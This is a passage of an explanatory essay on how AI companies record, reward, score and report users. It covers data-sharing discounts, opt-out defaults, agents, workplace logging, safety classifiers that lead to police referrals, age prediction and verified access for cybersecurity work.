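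Case histories also leave out programmes that nobody fights over, so these four disputes cannot show how often monitoring fails. Health questionnaires like Penn State's are common at large firms and rarely provoke a revolt like the one there.

A lack of protest counts as acceptance only if people know they are being monitored. Smart Driver gained millions of members with little public complaint in the seven or so years before the New York Times article, and would have looked like a success to anyone judging it by the number of scandals.

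## AI products that record what users do

AI companies also hold records of what millions of people have done, and many of those people, like Smart Driver's members, don't know how the companies use the records. Unlike GM, some AI companies offer customers something in return for their data. Most of these offers go to software developers rather than to people chatting with an assistant.

### What AI companies pay for data

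Developers use an API to send text from their own software to an AI model and receive its answers. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI does not train its models on this data by default, but gives some organisations free tokens if they agree to share it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, those that qualify get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts if they are in the two lowest usage tiers. Only an organisation's owner can switch sharing on, and the owner can switch it off at any time.

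The value of the free tokens depends on the model and on the mix of input and output, since output costs more. Suppose 80% of a developer's tokens are input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* prices one of the larger models at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a million tokens would normally cost

0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $7.20

A developer who uses the full million free tokens every day gets $7.20 of free usage a day for sharing them, or $216 over 30 days. Sharing can be worth more on the smaller models because their free allowance is larger. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. That makes a million tokens worth $4 and the full daily allowance of 10 million worth $40.

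Heavier users are paid less per token they share. A developer who sends Sol 10 million tokens a day shares all of them but gets only 1 million free, which is worth 72 cents per million shared. The owner can limit how much is shared by selecting only some projects.

Google uses customers' content to improve its products on the free tier of its Gemini API, but not on the paid tier. Until the end of 2026, its Gemini 3.7 Flash model costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens on the paid tier. A developer who moves to that tier to keep their data private, and who uses four input tokens for every output token, pays an average of $1.35 per million tokens.

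OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, pays much less. Customers can turn on a setting, off by default, that lets OpenRouter use their prompts and outputs to improve its product. In return, they get 1% off everything they spend on models.

| Offer | What the developer gets | Value per million tokens shared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 1 million Sol tokens a day | All of them free | $7.20 |
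| OpenAI: 10 million Sol tokens a day | One million free | $0.72 |
| Google: Gemini 3.7 Flash, free tier | Free use, within limits | $1.35 |
| OpenRouter: a model priced like Sol | 1% discount | $0.07 |

These figures reflect token prices more than how much developers mind sharing their data. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027, which will raise its figure to $2.70 even if developers feel no differently about sharing. Google's paid tier also has higher usage limits and more advanced models, so many developers may be paying for those rather than for privacy. OpenRouter's discount is a better test because only data sharing changes, but a customer who spends $50 a month would save only 50 cents and might not bother to look for the setting.

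The payment also does not always go to the person whose words the company records. Suppose a developer runs an app with 1,000 users, who together send Sol a million tokens a day. OpenAI's offer is worth $216 a month to the developer, or about 22 cents per user. Participants in Zou's choice experiment valued keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97 a month per person, or $2,970 for 1,000 users. The deal could therefore cost users almost 14 times what the developer gains. Zou's figure comes from hypothetical subscriptions, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. OpenAI makes organisations confirm that they have permission to share the data and asks them to leave out anything sensitive, but the organisation receives the free tokens.

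Two other companies have offered customers credits or discounts for sharing data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave $150 a month in credits to teams that shared their API requests, once they had spent at least $5, according to a copy of its *Free Credits Program*. In 2025, Anthropic offered a discount to organisations that let it train on their sessions with its coding assistant, Claude Code. The listed discounts of $1.125 and $0.09 per million tokens equal 30% of Anthropic's prices at the time for storing and rereading text, respectively, with its Claude Sonnet 4 model.

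That discount ran until 31 July 2025. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* still invites organisations to share their sessions, but it no longer mentions a discount and describes the benefit as better coding models for everyone. An organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps previously shared sessions for up to two years.

None of these companies has published what share of developers accepts. OpenAI's offer began in December 2024 and was due to end the following April, but OpenAI announced in *Good News! Extended* (2025) that the offer would continue, and by late 2026 it covered the company's GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI evidently considers the offer worth the cost, though this may not be because of the data, since free tokens also attract customers. At least one developer seems to have joined mainly for the tokens. In a forum post titled *I enabled data sharing, but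 the free tokens were not granted*, the developer complained that OpenAI was still charging for usage two days after sharing began.

### When users do nothing

People who use chat apps are seldom paid for their data, so companies rely on default settings instead. Anthropic used to be an exception. In August 2024, it did not train Claude on users' questions by default, though users could give permission for a specific response, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*.

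A year later, Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of individual users who allowed it. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied to free and paying users, but not to businesses, schools or governments. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to choose. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic presented its new data policy as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the policy allowed training unless the user disabled the setting. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic made everyone respond, whereas GM hid tracking among other features. But a user who accepted Anthropic's terms without changing the setting agreed to training. In the Facebook experiment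 by Lin and Strulov-Shlain, a preselected "yes" lowered the price people asked for their data.

Claude's users could refuse to let Anthropic train on their chats without paying more or losing features. Anthropic kept data for 30 days if users refused and for five years if they agreed. The longer period applied only to chats started or resumed after the change, and Anthropic said it would not use deleted conversations for future training.

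Anthropic promised that shared data would make its models more capable and better at detecting harmful content. Users get these improvements even if they refuse to share, and one person's chats add almost nothing to them, so someone who minds sharing even slightly has no selfish reason to agree. People who left the data-sharing setting on may have wanted to help, not minded sharing, or not noticed the setting, and counting them would not show how many belong to each group.

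Anthropic's main rivals were already training on users' chats. A study described by Stanford University (2025) found that six leading US companies fed users' inputs back into their models, and that only some let people opt out. The study's lead author, Jennifer King, said "Absolutely yes" when asked whether users should worry about their privacy.

OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and on tasks in Codex, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for sharing full coding environments, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it.

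Google makes it less convenient for Gemini users to refuse AI training, because those who refuse also lose their chat history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Keep Activity setting controls both whether Google saves a person's chats and whether it may use them to improve its AI. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default when the setting is on, and for 72 hours when it is off. GM's screens similarly tied vehicle alerts to tracking, although Google explains the connection in its notice.

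Turning off Keep Activity does not end human review either. Reviewers no longer read the user's future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public. If a reviewer has already seen a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even after the user deletes their history. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This separation may not satisfy everyone, since Zou's respondents minded human review far more than training.

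On 24 April 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, began training AI on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant, including subscribers, unless they opted out. The data includes prompts, suggestions and surrounding code. People who had already refused an earlier kind of data collection stayed opted out, and opting out did not remove any features. GitHub does not train on stored private projects, but it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone works on one.

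Replit, a service for building software with AI, lets subscribers on its Pro plan opt out of monitoring, so users on cheaper plans would apparently have to pay for an upgrade to do so. This is the closest of these arrangements to charging people who refuse monitoring.

| Product | If an individual user changes nothing | Cost of refusing | What the company may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training allowed | None | Conversations the user rates |
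| Claude | The user must choose to continue | None | Conversations flagged for safety review |
| Gemini app | Training allowed | The lasting record of chats | Chats for safety checks; chats sent with feedback |
| GitHub Copilot | Training allowed | None | Data needed to run the service |
| Replit | Training allowed | Apparently a Pro subscription | Content already collected |

The entry on safety review for Claude comes from Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of "no"* (2026), which compares the companies' privacy documents. Because of the exceptions, "opted out" covers several different arrangements, and opting out of training does not opt a person out of recording.

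OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub do not train on business customers' data by default, though they do for individual users. Tom's Guide reports the same split at Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant trains by default on conversations from personal accounts but not from work or school accounts. Companies evidently expect business buyers to object to training. This is some evidence that informed customers with bargaining power do not accept it without getting something in return, though businesses also have trade secrets and legal duties that most individuals don't.

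As more companies train on user data by default, individuals have fewer alternatives, as drivers do when more insurers adopt monitoring. GitHub defended its change partly by saying that it matched established industry practice.

### How many people opt out

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub have not published how many of their users refuse to let their data be used for training. The nearest figure comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Cursor said half its users had turned on "privacy mode", in which neither Cursor nor the companies whose models it uses train on a user's code.

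Half is high compared with the 18% of Zou's respondents who had ever paid for better privacy. But privacy mode is free, and programmers have unusually good reasons to use it, since many work with code that belongs to an employer or a client.

The figure also combines users with different defaults. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that individuals have to switch privacy mode on, whereas teams have it on from the start. Suppose 30% of users belonged to teams and all of them kept it on. The remaining 20 of the 50 percentage points would come from individuals, who make up 70% of users, so only 29% of individuals would have chosen privacy mode. If half of all users belonged to such teams, the figure could reach 50% without any individual switching it on. To show the effect of the default, Cursor would have to publish separate rates for individuals and teams.

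A product can also collect data that its settings don't describe. In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI, was sending customers' entire code repositories to storage the company controlled. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that this appeared to be far more than the tool needed to answer requests, and that the files could include passwords and access keys. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. Developers who had accepted the recording of their requests had not necessarily accepted the uploading of their repositories, so their use of the product is little evidence of whether they would have.

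### Recall and personal agents

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new range of Windows computers. The feature would take frequent screenshots of whatever a person was doing, so that they could later search for a web page or message they half remembered. Microsoft planned to have it on by default, which quickly led to a dispute.

Recall's screenshots stayed on the computer, so Microsoft gained no new store of data. Security researchers objected that anyone who broke into the machine could find months of private messages and bank details in one place. Microsoft soon switched Recall off by default, which MSPoweruser's *OpenAI reveals that data from free and Plus users is used* called "a rare win for users". The company then delayed the release to improve security, and in April 2025 began offering Recall to the public as an opt-in feature. People who leave it off lose only the search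 tool.

The backlash against Recall came before most people could try it, so it shows what researchers, journalists and worried customers thought, not how many users would opt in. Some people may well have wanted it, but Microsoft has not published how many switched it on.

Personal agents need access that is in some ways wider, because they use a person's accounts to carry out tasks such as answering email or booking a trip. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

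Comparing Muse's ten million sign-ups with the complaints about Recall does not show that the public prefers agents. The sign-ups equal less than 3% of the two countries' population, and they include anyone who created an account out of curiosity and never connected their email. A new product can succeed with 3% of people even if most of the others dislike the idea.

Still, agents might meet less resistance. A person who asks an agent to sort out their inbox can see why it needs to read their email, whereas Recall would have recorded everything in case some of it proved useful. Users also connect accounts one at a time and can leave out their bank or doctor. Tran and colleagues' respondents were very reluctant to give a chatbot their email, but they might have answered differently about a product that needed it to work.

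That reasoning covers access for the task, but companies may also use the data for other purposes. When people connect other apps to Gemini, Google saves information from those apps and may use it to improve Gemini as well as to carry out requests. Depending on the features and permissions a person uses, this information can include contacts, call and message logs, screen contents, and the browser cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. Connecting an account to get one email answered can therefore expose much more than that email.

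University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's web browser, which can use ChatGPT to plan a schedule or order ingredients for dinner. To do this well, the browser tracks what users do online, which the university considers a serious security risk that many users overlook. Those users have accepted the convenience without fully weighing the risk.

Agents can also do harm by mistake. Google warns that Gemini may unexpectedly make purchases or share data with other people, and tells users to watch its web browsing closely and interrupt if necessary. A Snapshot device could misjudge a hard brake, but it could not send a driver's personal files to other people. People deciding whether to accept an agent therefore have to judge how reliable it is as well as how much they mind being recorded.

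These products can also affect other people's privacy. Google's notice gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. The user chose to connect the account and gets the summary, but the contact may never have used Gemini. This is a direct example of the data externality in the economic models, and high numbers of sign-ups are not evidence that the senders agreed.

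### Recording at work

Employers can also agree to share their staff's data. When an organisation joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program, an administrator accepts the terms and the setting applies to every member. Anthropic tells members that their organisation has joined, and collects data only from their work in Claude Code, not from its chat apps. Anthropic uses the data for training and currently advertises no discount in return. An employer loses nothing by refusing, but a programmer who objects has to persuade the administrator or stop using the tool. An employer's decision to join is therefore not evidence that its staff agree.

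GitHub announced in 2026 that it had begun training Copilot on data from Microsoft employees during the previous year, and that it would add data from its own employees. GitHub reported a meaningful improvement, with programmers accepting more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. The company gets a better product to sell, and employees get a better assistant, but so do customers who share no data.

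GitHub did not report whether Microsoft's employees could refuse, how long it keeps their data or how they reacted. Individual customers can opt out without losing any features, and GitHub does not train on data from businesses that buy Copilot for their staff. Microsoft's programmers may have had less choice than either kind of customer, although the code already belonged to Microsoft and some employees may have been glad to improve a tool they used every day.

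Employers may use such records for more than training. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a Compliance API that gives organisations access to usage data and content from their staff's use of Claude. Employers can use it for audits, for instance to check whether someone has pasted in customers' details. A manager could also use it to count how often each person uses AI, or to see who needed help with something basic. Workers who expect this may ask fewer questions, which would make the tool less useful to them and to their employer.

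Employers can also use their control to protect staff from the AI company. Cursor lets administrators turn on privacy mode for a whole organisation and prevent anyone from disabling it. This stops training on the organisation's code but gives workers no more say. At work, the employer usually decides what the AI company may keep and what the employer itself may read.

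## AI products that score users or intervene

AI companies also check conversations for signs of danger, such as threats, talk of suicide, child abuse or attempts at hacking. Depending on what they find, they may refuse a request, close an account, alert a parent or call the police. Users get no discount for accepting these checks and usually can't decline them. Opting out of training doesn't switch the checks off.

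### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with possible violence. The process works roughly like this:

1. Software scans what users write, upload and do. It includes classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a message is to belong to a category such as "threat of violence".
2. The system flags a conversation or account if the estimate passes a threshold. It might, for instance, flag anything it rates as at least 80% likely to be a threat.
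3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation.
4. OpenAI acts on the decision. It may ban the user and try to stop them from opening new accounts. It tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".
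5. A user who disagrees with a ban can appeal.

Milder action often needs no human reviewer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that its automated tools typically lead to a warning or a blocked answer, and that bans are rare. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat by itself if someone seemed fixated on violence. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

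| Action | Usual reason | Does a person review it first? | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or blocked answer | Content that may break the rules | Not usually | The user |
| Ended chat | Fixation on violence or on harming someone | No | The user, and sometimes a linked parent |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Signs of serious self-harm risk | Yes | The parent or contact |
| Ban | A serious breach of the rules | Yes | The user |
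| Police report | Imminent and credible risk to other people | Yes | The police |

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. When someone talks about suicide, ChatGPT points them to professional help and OpenAI does not contact the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not disclose which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of this information.

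Reports about child abuse are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Over the same six months, governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data. In urgent cases, OpenAI now seems to initiate contact with the authorities more often than they do.

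### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 10 of them pose a serious threat to somebody. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 1,009 people it flags, fewer than 1% are dangerous.

Human review greatly improves this. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and pass on 8 of the 9 real threats.

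| Stage | Real threats | Innocent people | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported after review | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Even with reviewers this good, more than half the people reported to the police would be innocent, and the reviewers would dismiss one real threat. They would also read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people. Zou's respondents particularly disliked this kind of review, even though it protects people from false reports.

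If a higher threshold meant the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent users but caught only 6 of the 10 dangerous people, reviewers would read about 106 people's chats instead of 1,009. But the classifier would miss 4 dangerous people instead of 1.

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real referrals are much rarer. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in three months is at most about one per million users. The company may set a stricter standard than the reviewers in the example, or real threats may be rarer than the example assumes. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of the referrals were mistaken without knowing how they turned out.

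Flags are more reliable when the problem is more common. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If 1,000 in every million users were in a suicidal crisis, the same classifier would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so nearly half its flags would be right. A mistake would also do less harm, because a wrongly flagged user might only see the number of a crisis line. So it is reasonable to offer such help automatically but to have a person check before calling the police.

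A wrong driving score usually does limited harm. It is based on months of trips, so one misread hard brake hardly changes it, and the driver can improve it or move to another insurer. If 1,000 drivers each wrongly paid a $60 surcharge, they would lose $60,000 in total. The 10 innocent people reported to the police would lose more, $100,000, if each lost $10,000 in legal fees and missed work, and some might also spend time in custody. The drivers had at least accepted the risk of a bad score in return for a likely discount.

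The average user's risk of a false report is ten in a million, so a loss of $10,000 from such a report has an expected cost of 10 cents. But this average is a poor guide to how acceptable the system is to crime novelists, war reporters and people recovering from abuse, who face a higher risk because they have more reason than most to write about violence. If all 1,000 false flags fell on a group of 20,000 such users, each would have a 5% chance of a stranger reading their chats.

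### When companies told the police, and when they did not

The best-known missed threat ended in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old who had described violent scenarios. Staff considered telling the police but banned the account instead, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). In February 2026, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Canadian police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

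OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". The company also told reporters that it tries to balance users' privacy with public safety. The ban had little effect because the user opened a second account. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI found this account only after police named the suspect.

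Canadian ministers met OpenAI and called the meeting "disappointing". Two days later, OpenAI said it would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to the news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Victims' families have since sued the company.

The software had flagged the right account and human reviewers had seen it, so a better classifier would not have helped. The reviewers' decision looks terrible in hindsight, but most people who write violent fantasies never kill anyone. It is unclear whether the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them.

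OpenAI's published criteria now let reviewers refer someone who has not named a target, a weapon or a date. This should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge killer, but it will also lead to more reports of people who would never have hurt anyone. Public pressure mostly pushes companies to report more people, because a company's failure to report a killer becomes widely known, while someone wrongly reported may prefer to keep it private.

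In another case, a referral led to a guilty plea. In spring 2026, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff. The police also had evidence from outside the chats, because the woman had saved many harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on USA Today's coverage.

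A Brazilian case described by Rijo is harder to judge. A farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. After a tip from OpenAI reached Brazil through the FBI, he spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. The replies can matter, for instance if they show that the user had asked for help with a story.

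Anthropic made at least two such reports in 2026, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

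About six weeks later, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. If so, she probably did not realise that anyone else might read her messages, so her use of Claude is not evidence that she accepted monitoring.

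Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides whether to report a user, what standard they apply or how quickly they must act, but does not argue that it should have kept quiet in either case. In the San Francisco case, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, which would have been too late to stop an attack that weekend. US law leaves companies a lot of discretion. It allows them to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

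### Guessing ages and alerting families

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that the company also uses a model to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour and account details. If the model estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI automatically moves them to ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version. The system keeps checking, so someone who has used the adult version for months can still be moved.

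Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can correct this through Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults had got stuck in the teen version, and that many objected more to handing over further personal details than to the extra step. An adult locksmith who refused to verify their age might no longer get practical answers about security systems from ChatGPT, because OpenAI withholds these from teenagers even when a question looks harmless.

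ChatGPT's age checks resemble unravelling, because ChatGPT may treat an adult who doesn't prove their age as a child. OpenAI has called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The compromise could be smaller if OpenAI learned only that someone was over 18. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* similarly questions whether keeping teenagers safe has to mean less privacy.

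ChatGPT's parental controls are closer to opt-in monitoring. A parent or a teenager can send an invitation, and the other has to accept before OpenAI links their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then change settings and block ChatGPT at chosen hours, but can't read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of an eating disorder. It also alerts the parent if it permanently closes the teenager's account over violence. Alerts describe the type of concern but don't include the chat.

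A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent, so the parent knows the alerts have stopped. A teenager who wants privacy for harmless reasons may therefore stay linked because leaving would look suspicious. Many teenagers may also have joined only because a parent insisted, so even a high number of linked accounts would be weak evidence that teenagers accept the arrangement.

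Adults have a more clearly voluntary option called Trusted Contact. A user names one person, who must accept the role. If software and then a trained reviewer find signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT may send that person a short message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the message gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no details of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement. Users lose nothing by ignoring the feature, so take-up would be good evidence of how many people want this kind of help. OpenAI has not published how many people use it, or how many families use parental controls.

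In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Its testers found that the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A family can therefore accept the monitoring without getting all the protection it expected.

### Verified access: an insurance discount paid in capability

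Identity checks for cybersecurity work are the closest match in AI to an insurance discount. A security engineer may ask a model to write code that exploits a flaw in their company's network, to prove that the flaw is real. An ordinary model may refuse because a criminal could use the same code. OpenAI will let some models refuse less often if the engineer proves who they are and what they do.

OpenAI first tested this with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. By April 2026, it was focusing less on restricting its models and more on verifying their users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The scheme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product range, and OpenAI describes two levels of approval.

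| Level | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | The usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations, and approved individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but normally not on the newer GPT-6.2 models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, plus specialised cybersecurity models |

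Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. They must also agree to use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test. Some safeguards remain after approval, and users still have to switch on the reduced refusals.

The bargain resembles Snapshot's in several ways. People give information to show that they are a lower risk than the company would otherwise assume, and get better terms in return. Those who don't opt in keep the ordinary product. Honest security professionals have the most to gain from opting in, which should produce advantageous selection.

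But unlike a driver, who can earn a discount by driving well, a talented hobbyist can't earn Daybreak Red through good behaviour, because individuals can't apply for it. OpenAI also turns away children and anyone who wants to offer Daybreak's features to outside customers. Buying more from OpenAI does not guarantee approval. The company has good reason to be stricter than an insurer. An insurer that misjudges a driver loses some money, but an attacker who passes OpenAI's check gets a powerful tool, and even a genuine ID doesn't show what someone intends to do.

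Greater privacy can also limit which models a customer can use. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might limit these customers' access to its more permissive cybersecurity models because it could see less of what people were doing. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, OpenAI now requires projects with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. This suggests that some customers can keep both their privacy and access to the model if they accept another form of checking.

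How much users lose by staying unverified depends on how often the ordinary models refuse. Daybreak Blue gives individuals fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, so the same check is not enough for the newer model. If OpenAI keeps raising the standard as its models improve, independent researchers could fall further behind large companies, even if they have nothing to hide.

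In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI has not published how many people applied, how many it rejected or how many eligible people never applied, so these numbers don't give a take-up rate. A high rate would also be hard to interpret, since some people would apply because the model had refused to help with their normal work.

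### Protecting people without driving them away

The strongest argument for compulsory checks is that they protect people who are not using the product. The Florida man's ex-girlfriend had no say in what he typed, and he had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. An opt-in system would have been unlikely to help her. If a company offered a free subscription to anyone who accepted safety checks, it would probably attract mostly harmless users, because someone planning a murder would have a strong reason to refuse. This advantageous selection, which helps insurers attract careful drivers, would defeat a system meant to find the few dangerous people.

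Children are another reason to intervene, because they may not understand the risks they are accepting. Nearly a third of American teenagers use AI chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey cited in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harm to their children, a claim the company disputes. To protect children from users, OpenAI announced new measures in November 2026 to interrupt attempts at child sexual abuse and direct the people responsible towards help, according to *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

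For people in crisis, better answers may do more good than alerts, and they don't require telling anyone else. ABC7 News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than the earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI's test measured the models' answers, so it does not show how many people the change helped.

The main harm of these checks may be that people who fear being flagged stop asking about violent thoughts, an abusive partner or a drug overdose, even when the answer could keep them or others safe. Therapists have faced a similar problem since the Tarasoff case in the 1970s, when California's highest court ruled that they have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. A patient who knows about that duty may hide the thoughts that most need treatment. 虎嗅网 raises the same worry about ChatGPT.

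There is little direct evidence of how often people censor themselves with AI. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *I got flagged and I do not want to lose my account*, a user wrote that they would now stress that they were speaking in general terms, though they went on using ChatGPT. The Bard user who advised others to type nothing private was similarly cautious. These examples don't show how many people censor themselves or what they lose by it. Studies of workers give some reason to expect a strong reaction, since people object most to monitoring that leads to punishment.

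AI companies could measure the effect much better than outsiders can, by checking whether questions about abuse, overdoses or intrusive thoughts fell relative to questions about cooking after a widely reported arrest. A fall would show how far the news had changed what people typed, but it would not prove that they had gone without help, as some might have called a doctor instead.

Self-censorship can also weaken the checks. A driver who wants a better score generally has to drive better, while a chatbot user can avoid a flag by leaving something out. Suppose publicity about arrests led 5 of the 10 dangerous people in the earlier example to keep their plans to themselves. The classifier would then catch only 4 or 5 people but still wrongly flag about 1,000. Some of those who kept quiet might give up their plans, but others would go ahead without leaving a warning.

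Users can also move to a model that nobody monitors. In another forum thread, *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, someone suggested running a model on a home computer, where there is no account to ban. A user replied that nothing their computer could run compared with GPT-4. Free models have improved much since then, so users now give up less by moving. A novelist who leaves loses some convenience, and the AI company loses a customer. If a dangerous person leaves, the company also loses its chance to notice them. The Tumbler Ridge killer opened another ChatGPT account instead of leaving.
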